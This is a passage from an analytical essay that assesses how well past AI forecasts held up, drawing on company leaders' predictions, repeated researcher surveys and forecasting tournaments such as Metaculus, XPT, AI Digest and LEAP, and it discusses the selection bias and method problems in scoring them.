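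He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was far off. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot about the forecast. Citing industry surveys, the chatbot estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of code in production, and it gave the forecast an F. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic.

The forecast was closer to correct for Anthropic alone, though it still missed its date. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked the forecast about seven months later. Its report, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into a shared code base. Amodei had recently said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when his interviewer pressed him, that it was true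 of many teams. The share might have been close to 90% if the count had included scripts that engineers run once and discard. Amodei had never said what to count, so he and his critics could each choose a measure that supported their view.

Redwood Research guessed that the forecast would come true after nine to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said on social media that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 gave firmer evidence that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a year after Amodei's window closed (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). The share probably passed 90% some months before that, so the forecast was late by between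 a few months and a year. Only one company is known to have reached the mark.

The milestone was also less significant than it seemed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a staff survey, the median estimate of the gain was fourfold.

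In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI might be handling most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months. This is a harder milestone than writing the code, so it is a new forecast, not a revision of the old one. The forecast period ends in January 2027. In September 2026 Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing Claude's work.

### Why lists of failures come out one-sided

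Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 failed predictions made between 1950 and 2025, each by a different well-known person. All but one were too early. This is weaker evidence of hype than it appears, because the list includes only claims that can be proved wrong and whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026.

Almost no pessimist can qualify for a list of predictions that missed their deadlines. A prediction of "never" has no date, and a prediction of "not before 2035" can be proved wrong only before 2035, so neither can miss a deadline. The only pessimist on the list is Hubert Dreyfus, included for his remarks on chess, but he gave no date and so doesn't meet the rule. Some of the optimists are also doubtful entries. Keenable notes that Minsky disputed the quotation attributed to him and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had only named the year he thought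 most likely.

A second list, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so Eric Schmidt's forecast that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics could not be listed as a success even if it came true.

A long, accurate list of failed predictions can point entirely one way even when the forecasts behind it are unbiased. Suppose forecasters as a group name a year for each of 100 milestones, and each year is equally likely to be too early or too late. Optimists say each milestone will arrive by its year, and skeptics say it won't arrive before then. About 50 milestones will arrive late, so someone who collects missed deadlines will find about 50 predictions, all of them too early. Someone who collects supposed limits that AI has passed will find about 50 predictions that were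 too late, because the other milestones arrived ahead of their dates.

In a blog post on mistaken predictions, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) recalled that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and argued that they were doing so once more. Todd, writing in October 2026, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Both cited real failures, but Todd's evidence is better for judging forecasts because much of it comes from panels whose members all answered the same questions in advance.

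Optimists can also protect themselves by leaving out the date, because a claim that AI will do something one day can't be refuted, just as a claim that it never will can't be confirmed. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

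AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that published forecasts skew early partly because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print their work. Optimists may also be more likely to become AI researchers. The people who record forecasts can add their own bias. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor made a public bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts roughly estimates that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys of similar people do.

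An unselected sample would have to include every claim made by a fixed set of people or in a fixed set of places, each logged on the day it was made. The criteria would have to be final before anyone knew the outcome. A claim that AI will never do something would need a version that can be checked by a set date, for instance the speaker's probability that AI will do it by 2030. Claims that are still unresolved would have to stay in the count.

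AI Forecast Ledger meets some of these conditions. It publishes its criteria, includes a few cautious forecasts, and finds that one of its five settled forecasts came true. But it selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and it logged Hinton's prediction in 2026, five years after the deadline. The one that came true is the Olympiad gold medal forecast, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said only that the probability was at least 16%.

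In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, something they expected after 12 months would take 16 to 18. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging gave up to 84%. But because they graded their successes as well as their failures, the result shows the size of the error as well as its direction. According to Todd, the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

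### How early were the company leaders?

Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a listener who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This rule allows up to three times the predicted wait, and it can be applied to the forecasts above. Simon and Hinton did not run AI companies, and Todd was judging only recent forecasts, so the older cases can show how widely his rule applies but not whether he was wrong.

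| Forecast | Made | Promised for | What happened | Within three times the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: computer chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | No |
| Simon: machines capable of any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet | No |
| Hinton: deep learning better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | More radiologists than before | Open until 2031 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | A handful in 2025 | No |
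| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Not in paid work | Open until end of 2027 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | March 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | By September 2026 | Yes |
| Amodei: 90% of code, everywhere | March 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | 20% to 40% elsewhere in January 2026 | Probably not |

The rule works for what AI can do inside the company that builds it. It works much worse for cars, where the technology has to be reliable in public, and probably for other companies' code, where thousands of firms have to change how they work. Fortune similarly calls Amodei largely accurate about when capabilities arrive and less accurate about their effects.

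Whether an error is "only a little" also depends on what it is compared with. Missing a six-month forecast by a year is a large error in proportion, but a small one next to that of the AI researchers who expected a solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. This comparison favors the leaders, though, because an 18-month review can show that a forecast was decades too late as soon as the event happens, but can't show that one was decades too early, since nobody yet knows how long the wait will be.

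The leaders' boldest forecasts are still open. In 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. In his March 2025 talk he gave a probability, which is rare among company leaders. He was 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do remotely.

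## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect answers to the same question from many people before anyone knows the outcome, including people who would never have published a forecast. Predictions that end up on lists come from people who chose to speak out, most of whom also chose their own question. The longest series of such surveys on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts carried out four times between 2016 and 2024. Each time, it asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do particular tasks, and when they would be able to do everything people do. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

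### How the answers become one date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six conferences and journals the year before, and 15% of them replied. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, because people with strong views about AI might be more likely to reply. In a pilot, offering $50 raised the response rate, and the researchers then offered it to everyone. They looked for signs that non-response had skewed the results and found none that would matter much.

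Each person answered questions about only four of 39 tasks, so each task got around 250 answers. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any of them wanted to. A random half of the respondents had to name dates: how many years until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance? The other half had to name probabilities: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For HLMI the last figure was 40.)

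Either way, each person supplied three points on a graph of probability against time. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalyses the raw survey answers from 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 50 years, but the mean answer was 25% because a minority gave much higher figures. Averaging the dates instead would not have given a useful result, because some people wrote "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years.

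### How the dates moved

The table gives the dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

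The best-known revision came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that period. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 figure as 2059, which was 37 years away, compared with 45 years away in 2016. The passage of time accounted for six of the eight years' difference.

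The table doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' description of the surveys as showing "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The estimates in three of its four rows moved later between 2016 and 2022 and then earlier. The 50% date for the full automation of labor, for example, moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. The estimate in the remaining row moved earlier both times, but only by one year the first time.

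Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040. The later survey's median of 2061 is not a 21-year revision of that forecast, because Müller and Bostrom asked different people and used a weaker definition of HLMI that covers only most professions.

If researchers had been correcting an old mistake too slowly, their revisions should have kept moving in the same direction. In three of the table's four rows, they reversed. This is weak evidence because three surveys give only two revisions per question, a single pair for Nordhaus's test. The forecasts are also dates, which can drift even when the forecaster is unbiased. The probability for a fixed calendar year is a better guide, and the table allows a rough comparison. In 2016 the average researcher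 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. In 2022 the chance did not reach 10% until 2029, so the probability for 2025 must have fallen. That revision was in the right direction, since 2025 passed without HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the chance of HLMI by 2047 rose to 50%, but it is too early to check that revision.

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 wave in September 2026, with "sooner than we thought" in the headline. By then the answers were 21 months old, and they predated the Olympiad gold of July 2025 and all the mathematical results that followed. If researchers have reacted to that news at all, treating the answers as the field's current opinion gives forecast dates that are too late.

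### New respondents or new opinions?

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a forecast date can change without anyone changing their mind. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more venues and had nearly four times as many respondents. To check whether this mattered, Grace and colleagues looked at the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

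Where respondents come from matters more. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But if their share had risen by 20 percentage points between the waves, the combined date would have moved by only about two years. Even a rise from none of the respondents to all of them would not account for the 13-year shift.

A different mix of question wordings can't explain the change either. The people who had to name probabilities gave later dates than the people who had to name years, and even their 50% date in 2023 was 34 years away, closer than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022. Opinion in the field did move, but the survey can't show how. Most researchers may have shortened their estimates by a decade or so, or many of those who published in 2022 may have been newcomers who had always expected rapid progress, while the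 older researchers hardly changed their estimates. The first explanation would suggest that researchers update readily, and the second that they update slowly. Only a panel that follows the same people can distinguish the two.

### How much depends on the question

The wording of the question changed the forecast date for HLMI more than the events of 2022 and 2023 did. Respondents who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, half as far as those who named probabilities. Adamczewski's figures for individual answers show a similar gap. The median respondent who named years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they weight them equally.

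The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the two 50% dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in the earlier waves. The questions also differed in other ways. People answered the occupations question after considering four particular jobs and thinking of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It seems unlikely that either difference explains a gap of 69 years.

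The survey also contained a third, indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for the full automation of labor. This calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been slower. If progress was accelerating, the forecast should be shorter than 19 years.

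Adamczewski tested whether fitting gamma curves to the respondents' answers had distorted the headline result. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed. The bad fits were a minority, and most of the rest were acceptable.

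Whether to keep the two questions separate does matter. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question and weights them equally, which moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. His figures give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also replaced the mean of the probabilities with the median, a change he has very little confidence in. This makes the combined curve steeper, but when he kept the questions separate, his 50% dates were close to the original ones, so combining the questions accounts for nearly all of the 26-year shift.

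He merges the two dates so that writers can't choose between them. Among 20 articles citing the survey, he found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and none gave only the later one. But the merged date, 2073, falls between two sets of answers and represents neither well.

Merging the HLMI and full automation dates can also hide a revision. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date moved 26 years later, so a merged date would probably have moved later. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, so a merged date would have too, however the two were weighted.

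### Forecasts for particular tasks

HLMI may be decades away, but AI has already done some of the narrower tasks in the surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do a task moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves and later for the other 11. The average change was one year. If each date had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved earlier about 6% of the time. Because the tasks are closely related, the split is weaker evidence of a general shift than that figure suggests.

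Over a longer period, most of the dates moved later. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Three had moved earlier and 15 later. Part of the apparent over-optimism in 2016 comes from the method. A gamma curve starts at the survey date, so its 50% date always lies in the future, and AI Impacts kept every task on the list, including any that machines had already done. If researchers in 2016 expected a task by 2022 and a machine managed it in 2019, the 2023 wave would still have produced a date after 2023, and the task would count as having moved later. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, respondents were still estimating when AI would write a good high-school history essay.

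The next table tracks forecasts for eight tasks and jobs. Each date is when AI was forecast to have a 50% chance of being able to do the task or job. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that year's survey.

| Task or job | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016 wave); 2033 at the latest (2023 wave) | About 2023, by most standards |
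| Beat the best Go players after practicing on no more games than they have | 2033 at the latest (2023 wave) | AlphaGo's win in 2016 doesn't count, because it had far more practice |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 at the latest (2023 wave) | No agreed date |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2033 at the latest (2023 wave) | Gold at the Olympiad, a similar contest, in July 2025 |
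| Write a New York Times fiction bestseller | 2049 (2016 wave); about 2030 (2023 wave) | Open |
| Drive a truck, as an occupation | 2027 (2016 wave); later in the 2022 and 2023 waves | Open |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 (2023 wave) | May 2026, if one result is enough |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 wave); about 2054 (2024 wave) | September 2026 |

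The survey had no question about the Mathematical Olympiad. The closest was about the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The question about Go was not about beating a champion, which AlphaGo had already done before the first wave. These dates are easy to misinterpret without the full task descriptions.

The largest change in the table is for bestselling fiction, which AI Impacts put at about 2030 after the 2023 survey. The date for automating the job of AI researcher moved a quarter of a century earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI researcher was the only one of the survey's four occupations with an earlier date than in 2016.

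#### Forecasts that were too early

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for the automation of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons than respondents had in 2016, when the dates were 2027, 2031 and 2053. The limit on gamma curves can't explain this change, because all three of the earlier dates were still in the future. Researchers had evidently decided that their field had been too optimistic about physical work. Similarly, the median answer in 2016 was that a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still expected this to take several more years.

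In early 2023 Patrick Levermore published *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, in which he judged which of the 32 tasks machines could do by then. By his count, the respondents had expected nine and machines had managed ten. He also tried multiplying or dividing all the forecast times by 1.5, and both changes made the forecasts less accurate. The original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for giving every task an even chance. So the researchers were poor at predicting which tasks would come first, but on average they were neither too early nor too late.

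This is the best evidence against the idea that AI researchers always underestimate AI progress. It rests on one person's judgment of loosely described tasks, and it stops at the beginning of 2023. It also provides little evidence about the tasks that respondents had placed decades away, which is where the big misses since then have been.

#### The unsolved problem

In 2023, AI Impacts added a question about when an AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. The combined answer was 27 years, or 2050. In December 2024, Todd reports, the median was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later.

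Researchers had therefore just moved the date four years in the wrong direction, but the whole revision could be noise. If the 2024 wave again gave each person four tasks from a list of about the same length, only some 160 people answered this question. Individual answers to such questions differ by decades. If their standard deviation were 40 years, the median of 160 answers would have a standard error of about four years. The more important result is that the date didn't move much earlier. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 three months before, but the median doesn't indicate that researchers saw it as a sign that hard mathematics was close.

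A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of success in 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would imply a probability of about 4% within the first 21 months. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027.

Unusually for this survey, the loose wording makes little difference here. OpenAI's staff steered the work on Navier–Stokes, so a strict judge could decide that the proof had further human input and doesn't count. The judge could then consider Anthropic's 3-SAT result of October 2026, which had no such steering at its core, but would have to decide whether that problem belongs on the list. Under either ruling, the researchers' date is more than 25 years too late.

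However, the wrong forecasts about theorems and unsolved problems should count as one error rather than two, because the same kind of system produced both results within five months.

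## Forecasts scored against outcomes

Most of the dates in the AI Impacts surveys are still decades away, and one person scored the few that have passed by making judgments about loosely worded tasks. Forecasting tournaments reduce both problems. Their organizers ask for a number or a probability with a deadline that is usually a few months or years away, and they decide beforehand how to settle each question. For five sets of such forecasts about AI, at least some of the outcomes are now known.

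### Opposite errors on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the forecasts were biased in one direction.

His check works for forecasts that give a full probability distribution. For each question, he calculated how much of the crowd's probability lay below the actual value. For an unbiased crowd, these figures spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Progress tends to beat the forecasts if most of the figures are above 50%, and to fall short if most are below.

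Over all 69 questions, the spread was even enough that a standard statistical test found no bias. But Prieto also separated the questions by subject and found errors that had canceled out in the total. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on particular areas of machine learning. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

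Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One covers the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Another, the number of new papers in a six-month period, may depend on conference deadlines. These doubts don't affect the finding about benchmarks. But most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so the finding may not apply to forecasts made since then.

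The crowd was also not very accurate. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this kind. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treats every value as equally likely gets zero. The crowd was no less accurate on questions with distant deadlines than on questions with near ones. When it expected too much progress, it often expected far too much. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th, although with a calibrated crowd it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th.

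Forecasts on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, also showed no bias. The participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and they scored much better, averaging 1.77 on the numerical questions. Only 34 questions had resolved, which is too few to check whether opposite errors canceled out there too.

### Two rounds on MATH and MMLU

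In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems that the group had released earlier that year. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The table shows how the forecasts for the first deadline turned out.

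| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Expert knowledge in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022) said in *Has Progress on MATH been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was much faster than forecasters predicted. They expected a gain of 5.8 points, only 13% of the actual gain of 43.4. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If such ranges are well calibrated and the benchmarks are independent, two or more misses out of four happen about 5% of the time. But these two misses were hardly independent, since better language models caused both.

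The timing exaggerated the miss on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. But the longer-range forecasts were also far too low. The Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but a Metaculus question written by Barnett (2021) had already resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

Better pay and better tools evidently weren't enough to make the forecasts accurate. The forecasters may not have tried very hard for a prize of $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $80 per participant, and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026, and it reached that level four years early.

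In July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the MMLU record rose to 86.4%, moderately above his median. The Metaculus crowd was a little more optimistic on both and did slightly better. Neither set of forecasts underestimated progress by a large margin, as the previous year's forecasts had.

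The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but again put MMLU much too low. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, nearly 14 points below the actual result. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods should give 74.2%. Of these contests, this one comes closest to showing the same crowd making the same mistake twice. But it isn't clear how many of the forecasters had looked at the question again since 2021, so part of the second error may be neglect.

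### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The full tournament report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025.

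The organizers gave participants four months to discuss the questions and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters did revise their forecast in response to facts in at least one case. Early in the tournament, their combined forecast gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, although the record had just jumped to 50%. They raised this forecast before the tournament ended, but by too little.

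The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one models achieved. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
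| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Figures like these would average about 50% over many questions for a well-calibrated group, because progress would beat its median forecast half the time. All four outcomes landed in roughly the top fifth of what the superforecasters had expected. A calibrated group would see this about once in 600 tournaments if the questions were independent, but it could happen as often as one time in five if a single advance in language models drove all four outcomes. The same calculation for the experts gives between one time in 28 and nearly one in two. The superforecasters' record is therefore poor on almost any assumption, while the experts' could be bad luck.

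The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants could not beat two simple algorithms, a forecast that nothing would change and a trend baseline. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than came from choosing the best group. Even so, the median did not beat the trend baseline, and the evidence that it beat the no-change forecast was weak.

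This is a weaker argument for trend baselines in AI than it seems. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, whereas benchmark scores sometimes jump. When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, they noted that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, so a straight-line extrapolation would also have missed the jump to 50% a year later.

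On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

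In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology, so their better results on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the field. The climate results also rule out the simple explanation that participants got AI wrong because they underestimated all technology.

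### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Two years later, the website AI Digest ran a survey about AI progress in 2025, and its respondents did much better. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people took the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, most of whom came through social media and a mailing list. The next table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes published by Epoch AI. The last column gives the expected change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and lower figures mean that respondents expected too little change.

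| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Expected change as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
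| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Roughly 700% to 900% |

On the five benchmarks, respondents expected an average of 90% of the actual change, whereas the Hypermind forecasters had expected 13% of it on MATH. The 90% average combines one large underestimate, on Cybench, with a smaller overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench forecast appears nearly perfect, but this is uncertain because the actual score comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI would have scored higher.

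Two of the worst forecasts started from outdated figures. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, because it didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. Adding the same rise to the correct figure would have given 72% and halved their error.

The starting figure for revenue was also too low. It was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. That growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the low starting figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a single year, which few respondents had thought possible.

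AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The median forecasts therefore have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. The weapons question could have been resolved differently, though. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest said in its interim report that it expected to leave that question unresolved.

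Respondents were unrepresentative of AI researchers. Almost three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had forecast it for 2047. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Despite expecting such rapid progress, respondents underestimated AI revenue by nearly half.

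### LEAP forecasts that AI soon overtook

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 carefully chosen experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who replied to its survey in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy research organizations. A low forecast from this panel therefore may not reflect the views of people who build AI.

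#### FrontierMath and programming

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the other panelists expected a lower score. The best score passed 32% a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro failed even faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the benchmark's hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

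A reader noted below that article that the hard set contained only 15 problems, which is a reason for caution. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model whose true ability is 33% could easily score 12 points higher or lower by luck. The question also resolves on the best score any model achieves on any set of problems, which favors lucky results. A careful forecaster would have allowed for this and given a higher number. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole miss, since the 53% Todd reports for the end of 2025 would mean eight problems out of 15.

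#### The time horizon

METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks they complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert three hours. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

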